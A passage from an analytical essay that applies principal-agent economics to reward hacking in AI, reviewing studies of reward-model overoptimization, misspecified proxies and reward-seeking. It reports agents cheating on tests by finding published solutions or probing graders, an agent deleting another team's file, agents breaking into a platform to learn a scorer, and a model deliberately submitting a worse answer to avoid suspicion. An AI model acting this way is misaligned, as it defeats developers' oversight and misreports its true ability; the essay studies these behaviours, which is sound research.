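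According to Wang and Huang's Proposition 1, the agent puts less than the ideal effort into every unmeasured dimension (or at most the ideal, if it can neglect some dimensions completely), which lowers the true objective. The proof compares the agent's allocation with the ideal one. In the agent's allocation, one more unit of effort has the same effective value in every dimension, so vᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ) always equals some number μ. In the ideal allocation, wᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ) always equals another number, μ₀.

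Every unmeasured dimension gets less than its ideal effort. Suppose instead that one got at least its ideal effort. Because returns diminish, its gᵢ′ would be no higher than in the ideal allocation, so μ/μ₀ would be at most 1 − λ. Every other unmeasured dimension would then also get at least its ideal effort. Measured dimensions have a ratio vᵢ/wᵢ above 1 − λ, so they would all get more than the ideal, and the total would exceed the budget, which is impossible. The agent's allocation therefore differs from the ideal, and since only one allocation is ideal, the principal loses something.

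The content platform from the AI theorem can serve as an example. If quality is the square root of effort and the budget is 100, the squares of the four qualities can again add up to at most 100. The proxy gives ad revenue and engagement their correct weights of 1. In the ideal allocation, all four attributes are at 5 and the total is 20. With λ = ½, the effective weights are 1, 1, ½ and ½, so the agent raises ad revenue and engagement to 6.32 each and lets diversity and well-being fall to 3.16 each, for a total of 19.0. An agent that followed only the proxy would get 14.1.

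With square-root returns, the agent achieves a share of the attainable value equal to the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the effective ones. Baker's model has the same geometry, but with rising costs instead of a fixed budget. Wang and Huang acknowledge that their Proposition 1 is an instance of the 1991 result, and claim novelty for what they derive from it.

### Omission matters, not the number of dimensions

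The second axiom requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than quality, which isn't enough to cause distortion. Suppose the platform's designer replaces the separate measures of ad revenue and engagement with a single score, the sum of all four attributes. The evaluation now has one dimension instead of two, so it is less complete by Wang and Huang's count. But the score equals the true objective, so the agent reaches the ideal total of 20 whatever λ is.

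The distortion in Proposition 1 comes from the formula for the effective weights, which isn't one of the axioms. The formula assumes that unmeasured dimensions get no weight in the evaluation, which doesn't follow from K being smaller than N.

Wang and Huang answer the objection that a single score could cover the agent's whole performance by arguing that such a score lets the agent optimize in only one direction and leaves all the others uncontrolled. But if that direction is the right one, the agent has no reason to move in any other, since that would use up effort without raising the score. The agent also receives scores for many outputs and can use them to work out how much each dimension counts. With two dimensions and a linear score, two well-chosen outputs are enough to find both weights.

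The number of dimensions in an evaluation is a poor guide to what it takes into account. ArmoRM, an open reward model, rates an answer on 19 objectives and combines the ratings into one number, using weights that depend on the prompt. By Wang and Huang's reasoning, its evaluation has one dimension, although 19 objectives affect the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly attributes reward hacking partly to the compression of rich human values into simpler forms such as scalar rewards. Compression does harm when it drops or misweights something, and a longer list of scores can have the same faults.

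A learned score will rarely equal the true objective, so a developer still has good reason to look for what the score leaves out or weighs wrongly. Producing more numbers won't necessarily help with this.

### The distortion index

Wang and Huang define a distortion index for each dimension, Dᵢ = vᵢ/wᵢ. The index is lowest for unmeasured dimensions, where it equals 1 − λ. They hope developers will calculate it before releasing a system, to predict which qualities the agent will overdo or neglect.

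By their Corollary 1, if all dimensions have the same returns to effort, a dimension with a higher index gets more effort. This holds reliably only if the true weights are equal, because effort depends on vᵢ, which is Dᵢ multiplied by wᵢ. Suppose factual accuracy has a true weight of 4 and formatting has a true weight of 1, the evaluation measures only formatting, with its correct weight, and λ is ½. The index is ½ for accuracy and 1 for formatting, but the effective weights are 2 and 1, so with square-root returns the agent spends 80 percent of its effort on accuracy.

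The index is a better guide to how far effort departs from the ideal. Ideally, 94 percent of effort would go to accuracy, so the agent puts too little into accuracy and too much into formatting, as we would expect from the two indices.

The corollary also uses 1 as the threshold for the index, above which a measured dimension gets too much effort and below which it gets too little. The correct threshold is μ/μ₀, which depends on all the other dimensions. On the content platform it is 0.79. If the designer gave ad revenue and engagement reward weights of 0.8 instead of 1, their index would be 0.9, and the corollary would predict too little effort. But the agent would give each 38 units, compared with an ideal of 25, because it would take effort from the two attributes that the evaluation does not measure.

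Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is Wang and Huang's main example. If human raters can't tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but wrong one, the reward model will give user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy. That explanation is plausible, but it involves wrong weights on two measured dimensions and doesn't require any dimension to be omitted. Their other example, unnecessarily long answers, doesn't fit the model as written, because the true weight of every dimension must be positive and a principal who wants concise answers doesn't value length.

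Calculating the index is also harder than Wang and Huang suggest. They propose finding rᵢ by differentiating the reward model, whose structure the developer knows. But a reward model takes text as its input, so differentiating with respect to accuracy requires a way to translate accuracy into text. The developer also needs the true weights, which they would get from experts or user studies, and λ, which requires comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation.

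Nadaf (2026) implements a modified version of the index in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models. The user supplies quality dimensions and test cases that target them, and the program estimates how well the tests cover each dimension. To validate the index, Nadaf proposes leaving one quality out of a reward model's training, calculating the index, training a language model on the reward, and checking whether the quality that gets worse is the one the index predicted. This would be a good test, but he lists it among the experiments he hasn't yet run.

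Another of his results suggests caution about inferring weights from a reward model. He ranked the internal components of two open models by their contributions to the score, then by how much the score changed when he altered each one. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. The test used only three pairs of answers per model and concerned components rather than qualities, but it shows that a developer can know exactly how a reward model is built without knowing what drives its scores.

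### Agents with more tools

Wang and Huang use the fifth axiom to argue that reward hacking gets worse as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, since the agent can use it well or badly. Many pairs of tools add another, because the output of one can be a bad input for the other. With T tools and a share *a* of pairs that interact,

N ≥ T + aT(T − 1)/2

If 40 percent of pairs of tools interact, ten tools add at least 28 dimensions and a hundred tools add at least 2,080. A developer who can afford to check two dimensions per tool would cover at most 71 percent of the dimensions with ten tools and less than 10 percent with a hundred. In general, coverage tends to zero as the number of tools grows if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of that number.

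Interactions between features are a concern. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 systems-programming tasks for coding agents, measures reward hacking as the gap between an agent's results on isolated checks and its results on held-out tests that combine features. But a test that runs many features together can check many interactions at once, so evaluation effort may not need to grow with the number of feature pairs.

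Wang and Huang then claim that distortion grows as coverage shrinks, citing Proposition 1, but that proposition only compares the agent with the ideal, not one level of coverage with another. The table shows the share of the attainable value that an agent achieves with many equally valuable dimensions and square-root returns.

| Share of dimensions unmeasured | 0% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
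| λ = 0.5, correct weight on each measured dimension | 100% | 94.9% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| λ = 0.9, correct weight on each measured dimension | 100% | 77.4% | 57.5% | 77.3% |
| λ = 0.5, fixed total weight on the measured dimensions | 100% | 89.4% | 55.5% | 19.7% |

As an evaluation covers fewer dimensions, the loss first grows and then shrinks if each measured dimension keeps its correct weight. An evaluation that covers only 1 percent of the dimensions has little influence on the agent, which divides the rest of its effort according to the true weights it has learned. The loss keeps growing only in the last row, where the developer puts the same total weight on fewer and fewer dimensions.

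The claim about tools may therefore be right, but it needs a further assumption about how the reward weights change, and it depends on what the agent does when nobody is checking. The formula for the effective weights makes the optimistic assumption that the agent has absorbed the principal's priorities in exactly the right proportions. An agent with worse priorities would do more damage in the unmeasured dimensions, but the evaluation wouldn't be the cause of that additional damage.

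The same examples also limit Wang and Huang's result on how better coverage and a lower λ work together. They call the two complements, but under their stated condition, lowering λ helps more when coverage is poor. Economists would call them substitutes, because each is more valuable when the other is lacking. Wang and Huang give an intuition for the condition but do not prove it. In the first two rows, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 causes a loss of 17.5 percentage points when half the dimensions are unmeasured and 39 points when 90 percent are, which fits the condition. But the loss is only 22 points when 99 percent are unmeasured, which contradicts it.

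They propose testing the claim about tools directly by giving one base model tool sets of different sizes and seeing whether quality falls further on the unevaluated dimensions. Their paper doesn't include this experiment.

### Two conjectures about more capable agents

Wang and Huang also ask what happens when an agent is capable enough to weaken its own evaluation, for example by producing work that is too complicated to judge. They present their answers as conjectures.

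Their first conjecture is that an agent puts all its resources into the work until its capability passes a threshold, after which it uses some of them to make the evaluation less effective. Their second conjecture is that past this threshold, the principal may be worse off with a more capable agent, at least over some range. They compare this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. In their version, the agent's objective never changes, but manipulation becomes more rewarding than the work as the agent's resources grow.

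Wang and Huang admit that they haven't shown that the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily enough to produce a single threshold. A more basic problem is that the agent in their model would never put any effort into removing a dimension from the evaluation. Removing one lowers its effective weight from λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ to (1 − λ)wᵢ, which lowers the most the agent can achieve. The conjectures require an agent that can raise its score without doing the work, like the geography teacher who handed out answers. Wang and Huang refer to such a "gaming payoff", but they don't include one in the agent's objective.

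### What drops out

Several parts of the economic model have no clear counterpart in AI. An AI system doesn't live on its reward, so it doesn't need the risk premium that a worker needs when her pay depends on a noisy measure. A noisy reward can still mislead training, though. An AI system also can't turn down the job, so the developer doesn't have to offer it a minimum payoff. The cost of effort becomes the cost of computation, which the developer pays and the agent may ignore. Giving the agent ownership of an asset would accomplish nothing unless it cared about the asset's value.

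The case for weak incentives still holds after these changes. Holmström and Milgrom's proof that a fixed fee is the best way to pay the contractor works even if he is indifferent to risk. The proof requires two tasks that compete for a limited resource, and an AI system's tasks can compete for computation, space in an answer or the capacity of the model.

Qualities can also be complements. Wang and Huang mention that more careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence, so effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one. They say this weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it. In the 1991 model, the best bonus was larger when tasks were complements. A developer would have to experiment to find out whether a particular pair of qualities compete or complement each other.

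Rewarding an AI system in training also differs from paying an employee a bonus, because the bonus changes what she does by appealing to what she already wants, while reinforcement learning changes the system itself. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), which builds on the multitask model, tested incentives on systems that were already trained, in 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks. Wording the prompt as an incentive had no detectable effect on success. A policy that allocated resources to the agent raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. Su treats this allocation as an incentive, but extra resources would help a system even if it didn't want anything.

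### Useful work without a reward

A flat salary makes sense only for an agent that does some useful work without a bonus. A reinforcement learner that starts from random behavior does no such work, and it learns nothing without a reward, so a developer with a flawed reward can't simply remove it.

A pretrained language model may meet the condition, since it has learned to write, calculate and program by predicting text. It may also meet the other requirement for a flat salary, which is that it be willing to divide its effort as the principal wishes. However, much of that willingness typically comes from earlier training on human feedback. For such a model, a flat salary corresponds to adding no further reward for the task at hand.

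Some evidence suggests that models will do useful work even when it doesn't increase their reward. Holmström and Milgrom warned that rewarding people for individual projects would draw them away from teamwork, where their contributions are harder to measure. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave language models a similar choice. A model could answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee to discover a hidden hazard that threatened another agent. He varied the fee and the model's share of the team's reward, and fixed the partner's behavior so that helping always led to success.

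OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped the other agent when helping had a slightly lower payoff than answering its own question, and always helped when the payoff was slightly higher. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46 percent of the cases where helping reduced its net payoff, and Claude Fable 5 in 98 percent, although both could work out which choice had the higher payoff. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent safe.

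This kind of generosity may not be stable. In another version of the game, where the partners were also models acting freely, Fable 5 looked for the hazard in 56 percent of cases when looking was free, but in only 6 percent when it carried a fee of 0.15. The payoffs in both versions were numbers in a prompt, so the results don't show how much unrewarded work these models would still do if a developer trained them to maximize the payoffs.

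### Weak optimization as a weak incentive

The remaining parallels are mostly inferences from the models, and published work supports them only in part. The closest counterpart of a small bonus is a strong KL penalty. A language model that maximizes its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × exp(reward/β)

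Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, call 1/β the "reward strength". They say that their model is related to contract design but don't use that field's tools. Their model corresponds fairly closely to a contract between a principal and an agent. The reference model's behavior matches what the agent does without a bonus, the divergence matches the agent's cost of doing anything else, and 1/β matches the strength of the incentive. So a KL penalty gives an AI system something like the cost of effort that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine lacks.

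It also implies that, as the reward strength rises, the average of the true objective changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, taken over the answers the model currently gives. A little optimization therefore helps if this covariance is positive under the reference model and does harm if it is negative.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer. Poor answers have a reward of 0 and a true value of 0, good ones have a reward of 1 and a value of 2, and gamed ones have a reward of 2 and a value of 0. If the reference model gives poor answers 50 percent of the time, good ones 45 percent and gamed ones 5 percent, the average value rises from 0.9 at a reward strength of zero to a peak of 1.17 at a strength of about 1.15. It then falls to 0.61 at a strength of 3, and eventually to zero. If the reference model instead gives gamed answers 50 percent of the time and poor ones 5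 percent, the average value falls from the start and is 0.49 at a strength of 1. The best strength is then zero, as was the best bonus for one of the teachers.

Weak optimization can leave much of a reference model's bad behavior in place. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time, and a user who values that answer at 1 and a neutral one at 2. At a reward strength of 1, training on the user's true values raises the share of neutral answers from 10 to only 23 percent. Exaggerating the rewards to 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one raises it to 69 percent. They prove that, if rewards must lie between zero and some cap, the best scheme gives the full reward to every answer the user values above some threshold and nothing to every answer below it. But they assume that the designer knows the user's true values. If the reward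 omitted something the user values, exaggerating the reward would speed up the loss of whatever was omitted.

### Restricted actions and separate systems

Banning activities should also work for AI agents, since a developer can remove a tool more easily than an office can ban personal calls. But the rule for when to ban them seems to reverse. Holmström and Milgrom give an employee more freedom when her incentives are stronger, because wasting time then costs her more pay. Her temptations come from outside the job, whereas an AI agent's may come from the proxy itself, as when editing a test is the quickest way to pass it. In that case, a stronger reward increases the temptation, so the developer should allow fewer actions as optimization gets stronger, at least until the proxy improves.

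Su proposes that agents earn wider permissions through verified results, much as employees earn responsibility. This would work if the checks covered what the principal cares about, but with incomplete checks, the agents best at passing them would gain the most freedom.

A developer could also separate tasks by how easy they are to measure, training one system hard on whatever tests can check and another lightly, or not at all, on the rest. In the 1991 model, one reason to do this was to concentrate risk in a job with weak incentives, which no longer applies here. The other reason still applies, because a strong reward for one system doesn't take effort away from another with its own budget. Copies of a model are also cheaper than a second teacher. But some qualities belong to the same piece of work, as the machinist's speed and care do. If one system makes a program pass its tests and another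 makes the same lines readable, they will interfere with each other.

In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) provide some theoretical support for separate systems. In their model, a designer gives copies of one AI model different rewards, each of which can depend only on coarse features of the output, and then combines the outputs. They prove that this sometimes produces results that no single reward could. However, they don't sort tasks by measurability, and they cite the multitask model only for the idea that work on one task can make another harder or easier.

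Suppose a designer wants a reading list with one specialist paper on each of two topics. A specialist paper scores 1 on its own topic, and a general survey scores 0.8 on both. A single model with room for two items will list two surveys, because together they score 1.6 on each topic, while the two specialist papers would score 1 on each. If the designer instead asks two copies of the model for one item each and rewards each copy for a different topic, both choose specialist papers, and she can merge the lists.

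In this example, the designer decides how many items each copy may choose. In larger systems, a lead model often assigns the subtasks. If developers train it on a score that depends only on the measurable work, it has the same incentive as the school's timetable-maker to give that work most of the budget.

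## Experiments and observations on AI systems

Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent for passing a set of tests. The agent may write code that passes but that nobody else can read, because the tests don't cover readability. It may edit a test so that broken code passes. It may also learn to predict what the grader (the program or model that assigns the reward) will score highly, and do that even when the developer has asked for something else.

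The unreadable code comes from neglecting an unmeasured attribute, as the multitask model predicts. Editing the test exploits an error in the measure, and versions of the model that include manipulation cover this behavior. The model assumes that the agent pursues the grader's approval, so it doesn't predict that pursuit. A teacher offered a bonus wants the money from the start, but experiments must determine whether training on a reward produces a system that acts on its beliefs about the reward.

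### Optimizing a reward model too far

By 2022 researchers had often seen language models get worse when trained too hard against a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true objective. The gold model labeled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, which then served as proxies.

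They optimized the proxies by two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. With both, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell as optimization against the proxy continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score fits these formulas:

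best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains disappear. The gold score returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of its peak under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also fit samples of up to 60,000.

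Larger proxies had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty, like a smaller bonus, limits the damage from a bad measure but doesn't improve the measure.

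Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh labels during optimization, which resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of changing the proxy at intervals. Splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. But the calculation assumes that every round works as well as the first, so ten rounds could raise the gold score to ten times its original peak. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds, and they left testing it experimentally to others.

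Gao and colleagues note that these curves resemble what the theorem about incomplete proxies predicts, and both of their formulas eventually fall without limit. The curves don't confirm the theorem, though, because a fitted curve is weak evidence about divergences that nobody has reached. The gold score is also a single number, so we can't tell from its decline which quality of the answers suffered, or whether the proxy had left that quality out.

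Gao and colleagues attribute overoptimization mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen trained models write very long answers when a short one would have been preferable. In this case the proxy includes length but scores it wrongly, which is different from leaving length out.

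More recent work has largely confirmed the early rise and found a limit that depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in the gold score grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

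The part with K follows from a simple model. If the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy at divergence K from one that ignores the rewards can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The gain is therefore at most 2σ at a divergence of 2 and 4σ at a divergence of 8. The part with M means that the attainable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter, if we ignore how well comparisons carry over between prompts.

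Aouad and colleagues conclude that a developer should let the divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Less optimization wastes some of the data, and more risks overoptimization. Their formula levels off instead of falling, so it can help a developer decide when to stop optimizing, but it doesn't show how much harm further optimization does.

### More capable agents and hand-written proxies

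In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote the proxies by hand, so they knew exactly how each one differed from the true objective, whereas a learned reward model can have flaws that nobody knows about.

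With five of the nine proxies, the true objective fell as the agents got larger. In four of these, the fall was sudden because the larger agents had found a different strategy. In the traffic simulator, for instance, small agents merged onto the highway and slowed other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped on the ramp, as the cars in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment did.

Two of the proxies are closest to the multitask problem because they left out something valuable. The pandemic proxy counted harm to health and the economy but not political harm. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But they did so before the public could see much sign of an outbreak, which causes the political harm that the proxy omitted.

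The glucose proxy measured the patient's health risk but not the cost of treatment. Larger agents reduced the risk by giving more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. This is a loss only if the patient wants the cheapest treatment, as Pan and colleagues assume, and many patients would gladly pay more to reduce their risk. Even so, the agents clearly improved what the proxy measured by raising a cost that it left out.

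The true objective fell as agents got larger for only one of the four proxies that included the right things with the wrong weights. It fell for four of the five that measured something different or only part of the road network. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but this agrees with Baker's model, where moderate errors in the weights do little harm. Longer training can also optimize a proxy harder. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on a misweighted Atari proxy that seemed harmless as agents got larger, the true objective fell.

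In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and the true objective remained positively correlated even while the agent was doing harm. This supports Gibbons's warning about choosing a measure by its past correlation with value. They also tried to detect harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detection method scored below 60 percent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

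Gao and colleagues may have found that a larger language model didn't overoptimize more because they compared only two sizes, one five times as large as the other, while Pan and colleagues varied size by a factor of at least a hundred. A larger agent presumably does more harm mainly when its size lets it find a strategy that smaller agents miss, such as stopping on the ramp.

### Training one quality and measuring another

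Hong and colleagues tested the multitask model in factories by paying workers for quantity and secretly inspecting quality. The equivalent test for an AI system is to reward one attribute in training and separately measure another that the training doesn't reward.

Malenfant came close to this in the game where a model can pay to discover a hidden hazard that threatens another agent. He had a model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions to raise the game's score. With Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while the share of cases in which the model checked for the hazard fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent.

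The hazardous option in these games always had the highest visible payoff, so the model no longer needed to check. When Malenfant removed this pattern without changing the instructions, the team succeeded only 12.5 percent of the time. When he reversed it, the team never succeeded. Checking would have made success more reliable in unfamiliar games, but the score covered only familiar ones.

This looks like neglect of an unmeasured attribute, but the score deducted 0.10 for each check, so it discouraged checking rather than just failing to reward it. The method also changed only the model's instructions, and reinforcement learning on the model itself might have had a different effect.

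Malenfant also tried a better measure. He paired games that looked identical but had different hazards, so that no guess based on appearance could be right in both, and he credited each check for how much it contributed to the result. Under this measure, models kept checking whether the regularity was present, absent or reversed. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 then completed the whole process of checking, warning and using the warning almost every time. Three smaller models still had trouble using the information they received.

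*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that the effect of training on an unmeasured quality depended on what the training covered. The experiment started with a language model that had already had some training in compassionate values. One copy was then trained on examples of helpful answers and another on examples of code. On English questions that tested basic moral discernment, the original model scored 56 percent, the copy trained on helpfulness 22 percent and the copy trained on code 78 percent. The three models ranked the same way on a second English benchmark, scoring 58.0, 46.4 and 71.9 percent respectively.

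In the multitask model's terms, moral discernment could be a substitute for helpfulness and a complement to coding, but the evidence is weak. Two of 20 answers from the copy trained on helpfulness were partly gibberish, so some of its decline may reflect general damage rather than a conflict between helpfulness and moral discernment. In the multilingual version of the second benchmark, the two trained copies scored almost the same, 52.3 percent for helpfulness and 51.2 percent for code. Both copies also learned by imitating examples, without a reward, so the experiment tests only whether training on one thing changes another, not the multitask model's narrower claim about what happens when an agent maximizes a partial reward.

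### Agents that cheat on tests

There is much more evidence that agents exploit errors in a measure. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI systems, searched the logs of its evaluations and found that some agents had obtained solutions they weren't supposed to have and some had gamed the grader.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows most clearly how much cheating inflates a score. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited each of the 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. They cheated by, for example, searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from the test system's files. Like the supervised retest of the suspicious classrooms in Chicago, the audit showed how much cheating had raised the scores.

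Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. A harsher prompt listed prohibited behaviors and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the harshest prompt, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. The remaining cheating shifted from internet searches toward probing the test system, which suggests that banning one way of cheating can move some of it to another.

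The rates also depend on how investigators look for cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes beyond the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. AISI uses another language model to read each record of the model's reasoning and actions. Because this monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

Current models cheat at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 ordinary scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. The highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

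The most capable models therefore don't have to cheat the most, though a reader of Pan and colleagues might have expected them to. Developers may have trained the newer models not to cheat, or these models may cheat less because they can do the tasks honestly. The tracker can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in too many ways.

It also counts different kinds of failure together. Gray Swan's definition includes both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, Faisal writes, the user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of files, and the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent neglected the other team's work, but it did free up the space, so it hadn't exploited an error in measuring space. To test the multitask model with these data, a researcher would need separate rates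 for neglect and for tampering.

Incentives don't account for all of the cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and Vaid told them that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent of agents cheated. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated.

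An economist would expect this, since an accepted cheat is evidence that cheating is rewarded. But most agents also copied a cheat when it was labeled "rejected" in the record. An agent that cared only about getting its work accepted would have had little reason to do that. Simple imitation seems a better explanation, and the multitask model doesn't include it. The habit also carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

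Agents can also put a lot of effort into studying the measure itself. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked.

### Working for the grader

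A model that does what its developer intends and a model that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can score well without seeking reward in this sense, because training reinforced useful habits.

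The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy then uses more double quotation marks than the second, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

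The second party is necessary because a model that learns only the grader's preference might assume users share it. The researchers used documents instead of a prompt because models sometimes recognize such a prompt as a test. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or of OpenAI's leadership. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little over the run.

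In a more worrying test, the model could either keep a promise to be honest or break it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The differences are more informative than the levels, because at the earlier stage both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it had been before, probably by drawing attention to honesty. The upward trend in the coding evaluations also varied across evaluations, and it comes from a single training run without the safety training a developer would normally add.

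Even so, the experiment measures something close to λ in Wang and Huang's model, which is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent. Wang and Huang treat λ as fixed, but in this run the grader's influence grew with training. If that is common, more training could worsen the neglect of unmeasured attributes even when the reward stays the same.

Exploiting errors may also lead a model to seek the grader's approval more generally. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behavior toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points, although the preferences had nothing to do with cheating.

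Still, seeking approval differs from maximizing the score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case Anthropic reported in which its model Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent in Baker's model would have taken the perfect score.

It was similarly unclear whether the factory workers in Fujian were careful out of pride or because they thought somebody might inspect their work. Their employer could find out by convincingly ending inspections. An AI system's good behavior under a good grader is equally ambiguous, and a developer who only looks for neglected qualities may find nothing wrong until the grader changes or disappears.

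### Comparative predictions

Finding neglect in an AI system is only a weak test of the economic model, because Goodhart's law already leads us to expect some kind of problem. A stronger test would measure how the neglect changes when the developer varies one of that model's parameters, such as the strength of the reward or the number of tasks.

Malenfant ran a precise test of this kind, but for Holmström's earlier theory of teams. In that theory, people work too little because each bears the whole burden of their own effort but shares the benefit with the team. With the payoffs in Malenfant's game, an AI model that maximizes only its own payoff should look for the hazard when its share of the team's reward exceeds 0.35 plus the fee, or 0.45 when the fee is 0.10.

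Across the nine fees tested, the share at which GPT-5.6 Sol switched differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013, compared with 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, looked for the hazard more than half the time at every share and fee, so they had no switching point to compare. Some models can therefore follow a stated incentive closely, but the experiment doesn't test whether rewarding one quality in training causes a model to neglect another.

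Gao and colleagues varied the amount of optimization, and Pan and colleagues varied the capability of the agent. Both found that an increase can produce worse results. The multitask model allows this, but so do models in which the measure merely contains errors, so the findings don't distinguish between them. A sharper test would reward one quality, measure a second that competes with it and a third that benefits from it, and raise the strength of the reward. The multitask model predicts that the second will fall while the third rises. *Helpfulness Hurts* hints at such a pattern, but it changed the subject of the training rather than the strength of a reward.

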